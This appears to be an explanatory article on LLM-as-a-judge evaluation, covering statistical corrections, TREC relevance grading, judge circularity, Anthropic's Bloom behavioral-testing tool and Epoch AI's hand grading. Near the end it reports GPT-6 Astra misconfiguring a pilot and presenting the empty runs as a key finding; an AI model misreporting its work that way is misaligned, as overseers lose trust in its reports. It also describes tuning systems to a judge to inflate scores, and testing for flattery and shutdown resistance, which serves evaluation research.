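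The theorem doesn't cover the worked case, because the judge's agreement of 82 percent is well above the system's pass rate of 60 percent. In a more general version, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, labels can be worth up to 2/ε times as much. Here ε is 18/40, or 0.45, which allows a factor of 4.4. The actual factor is 1.63, so a judge that is more accurate than the system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed by much. If the same judge graded the system with 90 percent good outputs, the theorem would apply, and 100 labels would be worth only about 132.

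Savings were also modest in the experiments. On MMLU, where one model's answers again replaced the answer key, the best possible factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

Dorner and colleagues then had the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give the probability that an answer was right instead of a plain yes or no, which increased the savings. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, a stronger model than the judge, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 percent less accurate than the judge. They also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some areas. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject.

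These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses. Newer judges can avoid its limit only by being more accurate than the systems they grade. This is easier when checking an output is simpler than producing it. For example, checking whether a quotation in a product description appears in the customer reviews is much easier than writing a good description, and a judge with access to the reviews might make very few mistakes.

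### Can one set of labels serve several systems?

PPI needs new labels for each system, because the bias may differ. A team may therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for the errors of a screening test. It uses the judge's error rates instead of its average bias:

corrected score = (reported score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For system A, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, the true pass rate. If p and q were the same for every system, the team could measure them once and use them for all later systems. But system B's true pass rate is 64 percent, and applying A's error rates changes its reported rate from 53 percent to 39 percent, which more than doubles the error.

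The denominator, p + q − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A mismatch in error rates causes a larger error in the result when J is small, because the formula divides by J.

This happened in a test by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, who compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two larger models served as judges. Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, was:

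| | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 31B | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate labels | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges put the wrong model ahead, and their confidence intervals ruled out a tie. The shared correction made the mistake much larger. Weighted PPI got the order right but overstated the lead by about 9 or 10 points. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's, so their verdicts on Gemma's answers provided little information.

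Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting it with a confidence interval. If J is low, or clearly different between systems, the team should make a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better answer. Measuring J for each system offsets some of the labeling that sharing saves, since the team needs labels for every system to check whether sharing is safe. Sharing may still be unsafe after that check. In math, J didn't differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen.

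Changing the judge's prompt can also make an old correction wrong. Many prompts include a few sample outputs with their verdicts. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge becomes too lenient when most of those samples are passes, but an equally strong skew toward fails doesn't make it too strict. A team that adds three passing examples to the prompt should run the new judge on its labeled outputs again. It can reuse the existing human labels because the outputs haven't changed.

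### Deciding whether a system is good enough

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. The main mistake to avoid is then approving a system that fails too often. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the risk of a false approval near a chosen level, such as 5 percent, even though the judge is imperfect.

The test converts the limit into the failure rate the judge would report at that limit. Suppose the limit for system A is 50 percent. If the judge fails 70 percent of bad outputs and 10 percent of good ones, it would report 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 40 percent at the limit. The test then sets the cutoff below 40 percent to allow for chance in the judge's verdicts and for uncertainty in the 70 and 10 percent figures, which the team estimated from a small labeled sample.

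With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the cutoff falls to about 33.2 percent. The failure rate in the judge's verdicts is 34 percent, so the system is not approved, even though its true failure rate is 40 percent, well within the limit. An ordinary test on the 100 human labels alone would have a cutoff of about 42 percent and would approve the system with 40 failures in the sample. Adding the 10,000 verdicts makes the decision worse because 100 labels are too few to estimate the judge's error rates precisely.

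Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test beats human labels alone, and this judge doesn't meet it. A judge that failed 95 percent of bad outputs and 5 percent of good ones would meet it. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test did considerably better than human labels alone when the judge was good. PPI usually did better still, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues argue that their test is still useful because it shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes. No practical method matched a test that was given the judge's error rates in advance, and they call this difference the "Oracle Gap". Their test also relies on approximations that become less accurate when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing.

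### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

A small labeled sample can, by chance, give implausible estimates of a judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by estimating the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the latter within a range that the human labels support. If people find 40 bad outputs in a sample and the judge flags 28 of them, the method keeps its estimate of the share of bad outputs the judge catches between roughly 61 and 77 percent.

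The bounds can introduce a small bias, but they make the estimate less variable. Across tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, they reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI and similar methods. A version that set separate bounds according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9 percent reduction is equivalent to having about 10 percent more labels, and a 30 percent reduction to having about 43 percent more. The largest gains came when labels were scarce. With enough labels, variability shrinks and the bias could become the larger source of error.

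### Choosing which outputs to label

People normally label a random sample of outputs, but a team can also choose more informative ones. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate a judge's reliability, such as how closely its scores correlate with human ones. The estimate helps a team decide whether to use the judge, but it doesn't correct the system's score.

Their method uses other LLMs as stand-ins for people. All the models score every output, so the team can calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models overall. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only this subset. This assumes that a subset typical of agreement between models will also be typical of agreement between the judge and people.

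Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, using each of five models as the judge and between 5 and 50 labels. The average error was 18.7 percent lower than with random selection, and reaching the same error took 32.5 percent fewer labels. In one medical example, 25 labels worked as well as 50, which saves $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

A team that uses the method once may see no benefit over random selection. Averaged over 40 trials, the method beat random selection in 84 percent of the combinations of judge, data and measure. In single trials it did better only 54 percent of the time, and with 50 labels it was about as likely to do worse as better. The chosen subset is also not a random sample, so a team shouldn't put those labels straight into the PPI formula.

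### Can the judge replace a person?

Research projects often have several people label the same material. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether an LLM could replace one of these annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the LLM or the left-out person is closer to the remaining annotators. The LLM wins against that person if the share of items on which it is closer is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

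The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, and its size can change the result. Suppose an expert is closer to the others on 20 of 100 items, the LLM is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. The expert is then at least as close on 85 items and the LLM on 80. Despite this 5-point deficit, the LLM would win with an allowance of 0.2, but not with 0.1. A pass can therefore mean that the LLM is slightly worse than the person but much cheaper. The LLM also gets the largest allowance when it is compared with experts, whose judgment a team may have the most reason to keep.

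Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, and none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. On SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries, no model passed with plain instructions, but two passed when the prompt included four labeled examples. Results also varied within a dataset. In ratings of skin lesions from photographs, all the models that could process images passed on questions about color, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

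An LLM has trouble passing when annotators disagree a lot, because it has no consistent standard to match. Calderon and colleagues see this as useful, since it may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or a subjective task.

An LLM judge can pass the test and still have the wrong average score, because its mistakes may all lean in the same direction, while different people's mistakes partly cancel out. A team that wants to report a pass rate still needs to estimate the judge's bias.

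### Errors that human labels can't correct

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. If a rubric has no rule against invented quotations, the corrected score won't reflect them either. Collecting more labels makes the score more precise but doesn't fix this error. Feng and colleagues warn in their own work that any bias in the human labels carries over to the approval.

The corrections also can't settle disagreements about criteria. The EvalAssist users who disagreed about what makes an invitation inclusive would each get a corrected pass rate that matched their own labels, and those rates could be far apart. Pooling the labels would produce a rate in between that reflected no single user's criterion.

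Labels also have to be current and independent of the judge. Because of criteria drift, using labels from June to correct October's verdicts may move them toward a standard that people no longer hold. If the labelers saw the judge's verdicts and accepted half of the wrong ones, the bias in the worked case would appear to be 3 points instead of 6, and the corrected pass rate would be 63 percent. The 227 labels that give system A a margin of 5 points are therefore valid only for that system and one version of the rubric, and only if the labelers didn't see the judge's verdicts.

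## When is full automation good enough?

Every correction of an automated score needs human labels. A team could skip collecting them if an LLM judge ranked systems in the same order as people would. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the 2024 TREC exercise on search.

### Four ways of grading search results

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of grading relevance, using 77 runs submitted by 19 teams. A run is one system's ranked lists of passages for 301 queries. Grades ranged from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains an answer. The automated judge was UMBRELA, a tool that gives GPT-4o the query, the passage and the grade definitions.

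For each query, the organizers pooled the top 20 passages from the runs and graded them in one or more of these ways:

- Fully manual: a NIST assessor graded every pooled passage, about 332 per query, for 27 queries.
- Manual with filtering: UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and an assessor graded the rest without seeing its grades (29 queries).
- Manual with post-editing: UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and an assessor saw its grades for the rest and could change them (30 queries).
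- Fully automatic: UMBRELA graded the passages alone, for all 301 queries.

Filtering cut the assessors' reading by about 40 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues then ranked the runs by UMBRELA's grades and by the assessors' grades for the same queries, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

| UMBRELA compared with | nDCG@20 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 | nDCG@20, average of single queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
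| Fully manual | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.929 | 0.553 |
| Manual with filtering | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.616 |
| Manual with post-editing | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.718 |

The nDCG measures give a run credit for relevant passages in its first 20 or 100 results, with more credit for higher positions. Recall@100 is the share of the known relevant passages that appear in the first 100. If there are no ties, two rankings order (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs differently. At a tau of 0.89, the rankings from UMBRELA and the assessors therefore differed on which run was better in 5.5 percent of pairs, or about 160 of 2,926.

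Upadhyay and colleagues also compared the rankings from the two mixed arrangements with the fully manual ranking. Neither was noticeably closer to it than the ranking from UMBRELA alone, so they concluded that the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

That comparison put the mixed arrangements at a disadvantage relative to UMBRELA. UMBRELA's ranking used the same 27 queries as the manual ranking, but each arrangement that involved people covered different queries. A ranking from the filtered queries could therefore differ from the manual one simply because some systems did better on those queries. Any benefit from adding people would have shown only if it outweighed this disadvantage. The assessors also couldn't restore a relevant passage that UMBRELA had removed.

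Anchoring may have affected post-editing too. On single queries, rankings from assessors who saw UMBRELA's grades matched its rankings more closely (0.718) than those from assessors who worked alone (0.553). When UMBRELA gave its top grade, assessors working alone graded one step lower roughly 43 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for those who saw its grades. The two groups judged different queries, which could explain part of this gap.

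### Why the rankings matched

UMBRELA's grades for individual passages often differed from the assessors' grades, which were usually stricter. In the fully manual part, the assessors gave one of the top two grades to an average of 84 passages per query, compared with 110 for UMBRELA. For a query about what Marius changed in Rome, UMBRELA gave top marks to a set of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor marked it irrelevant. The assessors also made doubtful calls. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, which UMBRELA had rejected.

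Leniency doesn't change a ranking if it helps every system about equally. Mistakes that favor different systems on different queries also tend to cancel out over many queries. In random subsets of the manual queries, tau for nDCG@20 averaged 0.768 with 9 queries and 0.811 with 18, compared with 0.890 for all 27. An evaluator can tolerate many wrong verdicts when ranking systems, but not when checking whether a particular passage is relevant.

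Large differences in quality between the runs also helped raise tau, because even a rough judge will rank a very bad system below a very good one. Tau could therefore be high over all 77 runs despite a lot of disagreement about the best ones.

### The circularity objection

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) raised this objection, among others, in reply. Clarke and Dietz had both worked on the 2023 paper by Faggioli and colleagues, which found a tau of 0.86 between human and GPT-3.5 judgments but still advised against removing people from the process.

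Among the 20 runs that the assessors rated highest, tau fell to 0.51, which means UMBRELA ordered about a quarter of the pairs of runs differently from the assessors. The run that the assessors ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's ranking, and the run that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in theirs. UMBRELA was therefore least dependable for comparing top systems, which researchers usually need to do to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

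Their other objection is that LLM grading is circular, because an LLM that grades passages for relevance does the same job as a search system that sorts them by relevance. If a developer builds the judge into the system, the judge grades its own choices. One team at the exercise, WaterlooClarke, deliberately exploited this. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and sorted them by the results. UMBRELA ranked this run 5th, while the assessors ranked it 28th.

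Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They re-sorted every run by UMBRELA's grades and compared UMBRELA's ranking of the runs with the assessors' ranking again:

| Runs included | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

For the top 5 re-sorted runs, tau was −0.40, meaning the two rankings disagreed on 7 of the 10 pairs. Twelve runs now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

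The re-sorting also consistently raised the runs' scores under human grading. So a developer has a legitimate reason to put the judge inside the system, but the judge then stops being useful as a measure. A system gets the best possible score from UMBRELA by sorting passages exactly as UMBRELA would, so correcting one of UMBRELA's mistakes lowers its score.

### How much should the reply change the verdict?

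Based on the table, circularity matters less among the best systems than the argument implies. Tau for the top 20 fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement about those systems existed before any re-sorting. Tau may have fallen further for the top 60 partly because the systems became more alike. When a dozen runs lie within 4 points of one another on 27 queries, any two judges will have trouble agreeing on their order.

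Neither side measured how closely two human assessors would agree. Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and budget to have a second assessor grade the same queries. If the tau between two assessors' rankings of the top 20 were also about 0.5, UMBRELA would be no worse than a replacement assessor, and the remedy would be to use more queries. If it were 0.8, the objection would be much stronger.

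The original result still supports using UMBRELA to separate good systems from poor ones, provided developers haven't built their systems around it. The exercise can't justify using it to pick the best system. Scores were inflated from about 0.70 to over 0.95, which is a good reason not to report UMBRELA's absolute scores once developers have adopted it.

### What a system gains from knowing the test

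A developer can gain an advantage without copying the whole judge. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know the judge's prompts or its nuggets. They used 19 requests for reports based on news and web documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Human assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests, without help from an LLM. A judge built on Llama 3.3 70B checked each sentence of a report for nuggets and for support from the cited documents.

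Their system, Crucible, normally guesses what the nuggets might be, finds sentences that answer them and assembles a report. In one test, it also ran the judge's citation prompt on its own draft and deleted sentences that failed. The judge's score for citation support rose by 18 to 20 percent. In another test, it received the assessors' actual nuggets, and the share of them that its reports covered rose by 44 to 59 percent. With both advantages, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

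Perfect knowledge of the nuggets is an extreme case, but systems can predict some of them. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible correctly predicted that one nugget would cover how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Having people write the criteria therefore doesn't protect a test if a model can predict what they will write.

Dietz and colleagues do not believe the near-perfect scores reflect real achievements, but they have little human evidence either way. They compared a report from the basic system with one on the same topic from the system with both advantages, and disagreed with each other about which had more relevant facts. One of them found the second report's citations more faithful. Deleting badly supported sentences probably improves a report, just as sorting by UMBRELA improved search results.

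TREC's 2025 exercise is more informative. In one part, where the same kind of automated judge gave the scores, checking citations in advance raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another part, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a developer who had only the automated scores would have concluded that the citation problem was solved and that the methods were equally good.

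### Verdicts predicted from the rubric alone

A judge can also produce misleading scores when nobody has tuned a system to it. In September 2026, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reported that a small classifier could predict an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts better than chance when given the text of each criterion but not the answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had applied physicians' criteria to several models' answers to health questions. The classifier scored above 0.5 on standard measures, and in some cases above 0.8, after adjustments for one verdict being more common. A similar pattern appeared with criteria for research questions.

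This result is less serious than it sounds, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable from the criteria alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a specific drug, so anyone who reads that criterion can guess the verdict.

A second experiment rules out that explanation. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Both answers had the same criterion and conversation, so the difficulty was the same too. The judge changed its verdict in the expected direction for only 37.7 percent of the pairs. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check of their quality, and the judge was a small model from 2024. Larger judges may do much better, but a team can't assume that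 without testing its own judge.

A simple test is to give the judge answers that were written for other questions. If it still passes 40 percent of them on criteria they can't possibly meet, much of its score comes from the rubric rather than the answers. Because the rubric is the same for every system, this fault makes systems look more alike than they are. The judge may still rank them correctly, but the team will need more outputs to tell them apart.

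### Bloom: automated tests of behavior

Search evaluators have refined their procedures over decades, and they can show the judge a short passage. But a team testing whether a model flatters users or resists being shut down has to invent situations in which the behavior could occur. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automates most of this work.

A researcher describes a behavior and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

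1. Understanding: a model reads the description and writes a fuller account of the behavior and how it might arise.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios meant to bring it out, including the simulated user and the instructions for the model under test.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and any software tools while the tested model responds.
4. Judgment: an LLM judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another model summarizes the whole set.

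Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior. They say these tests took only a few days to plan, refine and generate.

People still control some of the criteria. The researcher writes the description of the behavior, and Gupta and colleagues recommend checking a small batch of scenarios before the large run. Bloom then uses that description to produce hundreds of specific situations and verdicts without further approval.

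To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. The two Claude models probably had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's prompts by studying these models' mistakes.

Forty transcripts are enough to show that the judge follows people's scores, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviors, with three or four transcripts each, so the judge could be poor at scoring one behavior without much effect on the overall correlation. Rank correlation also doesn't measure leniency. If the judge gave a 7 to every transcript that people scored 6, the correlation could stay high while the elicitation rate rose. Gupta and colleagues partly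 addressed this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high, and found the best agreement in the low and high groups.

They also tested whether Bloom could detect differences they had created. They instructed copies of Claude models to behave oddly in ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming more and more cheerful, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores than the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. This is better evidence of validity than agreement on transcripts, because it tests the scenarios as well as the judge.

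Scores can depend heavily on which model plays the user and the tools in the test scenarios. With GPT-5 in that role, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one for growing cheerfulness, compared with about 6 points higher when other models played it. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean either that the tested model behaves well or that the automated tester failed to provoke the behavior.

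Some comparisons between models were steadier than others. In a test of whether models favor themselves when they should be neutral, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least often in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three Claude models changed with how much reasoning the evaluator used. It would be fair to report that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but not to give a single ranking of the rest. The evaluator was also a Claude model, so circularity is a concern. Gupta and colleagues got a ranking similar to the one in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test came from the same company.

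### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a slower method. It gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. The two models also had similar scores, 164 and 166, on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a summary of benchmark results (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

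A later round tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

An organization that looked only at the index would see which models lead, but not that their work falls short of this standard. This doesn't show that automated grading is wrong, because both the tasks and the graders differed. Benchmarks tend to use work that is easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks. Isolating the grader's effect would require an LLM judge to score the same outputs with the same rubrics.

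A small number of tasks also makes it hard to compare two models. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, their average difference over 11 tasks has a 95 percent margin of error of about 17 points. The tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would then be consistent with a real difference of up to about 17 points in either direction.

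Hand grading also gave the scores a meaning that the index lacks. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65 percent if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the work was usable two-thirds of the time.

### More questions or more reading?

In its developer documentation, Anthropic recommends using many questions with slightly less reliable automated grading rather than a few graded by hand. But its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, advises teams to read transcripts, because otherwise they can't know whether their graders work.

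The advice about volume is right when the judge's bias is small compared with the chance error in a small hand-graded sample. The judge in the earlier example reports a pass rate of 66 percent when the true rate is 60. With 2,000 verdicts, its typical error is about 6.1 points, nearly all of it bias. A pass rate estimated from 50 hand-graded outputs has a typical error of 6.9 points, so the automated score is slightly more accurate. With 100 hand-graded outputs, the typical error falls to 4.9 points, and hand grading is more accurate. If the judge's bias were only 2 points, people would have to grade about 470 outputs to match its accuracy.

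A team needs some idea of the bias to make this choice, and it can get one by reading transcripts. Reading can also explain a score. In the Bloom experiment, self-promotion was the only quirk the tool failed to detect. The altered and ordinary models scored about the same, which looked like a failure of the test. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the scores were right, because the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the altered one.

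Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42 to 95 percent after people found faults in the grading and the tasks and changed the setup. Running the original grader on ten times as many tasks would have made the original score more precise without correcting the error.

Automation can also go wrong before judging begins. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who opened a few of the empty answers would have had good reason to suspect the setup.

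A team can therefore collect thousands of automated verdicts and still read a few dozen transcripts, including some from any result that is surprisingly good or bad, or exactly tied.

### Conditions that favor automation

Automation is safest when software can check the outcome directly. A program can confirm that a link works or that a reservation exists without a person approving each result. Even when a right answer exists, an LLM judge isn't necessarily a substitute for such a check. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to judge whether complex mathematical solutions are correct or code works, since the judge may not be capable enough. Removing people is especially risky when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, because such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

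The criteria also need to have stopped changing. TREC's assessors used grades that earlier exercises had defined, so UMBRELA had a settled standard to apply. Participants in the EvalGen study were still revising their criteria as they read. If they had automated the verdicts after the first five outputs, they would have applied a standard they were about to abandon. The gap on RubricBench suggests that models aren't ready to supply the missing criteria on difficult comparisons. A team can reasonably automate the fifth monthly run of a rubric that people wrote and revised, even if it shouldn't have automated the first.

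A judge can be less accurate when comparing systems than when deciding about single outputs, as long as the systems differ enough in quality. At TREC, a team could have used UMBRELA to cut the 77 runs to 20 and then had people grade those. The run that assessors ranked first would have been among the 20, because UMBRELA ranked it sixth. But UMBRELA's verdict would be a poor basis for telling a user that a particular passage contains no answer.

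The more harm a mistake can do, the more checking is worthwhile. Suppose a person paid $30 an hour takes three minutes to check the judge's verdict on a product description, and 5 percent of the verdicts are wrong. Each check costs $1.50, and finding one error takes 20 checks on average, so each correction costs $30. That isn't worth paying if a wrong verdict only leaves a dull description on the site. If a wrong verdict lets through a hospital summary that reveals a patient's identity, $30 is cheap. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, each correction would cost $1,500, and the hospital might still want to pay.

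Finally, developers shouldn't have tuned the systems to the judge. This condition is easy to violate, because each time a team keeps a prompt change that raised the score, it fits the system to the judge a little more. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems without seeing the prompts or nuggets. They also suggest judges that developers haven't used, and several prompts instead of one.

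A company can do this on a small scale by keeping a second judge that nobody uses during development. This judge comes from a different model family and has its own wording of the criteria. If the pass rate rises by 12 points with the everyday judge and 11 with the second, the improvement is probably real, although two models can share a bias. If it rises by only 2 points with the second judge, the team has probably improved its score more than its product, and people should read some of the outputs that the two judges disagree about.
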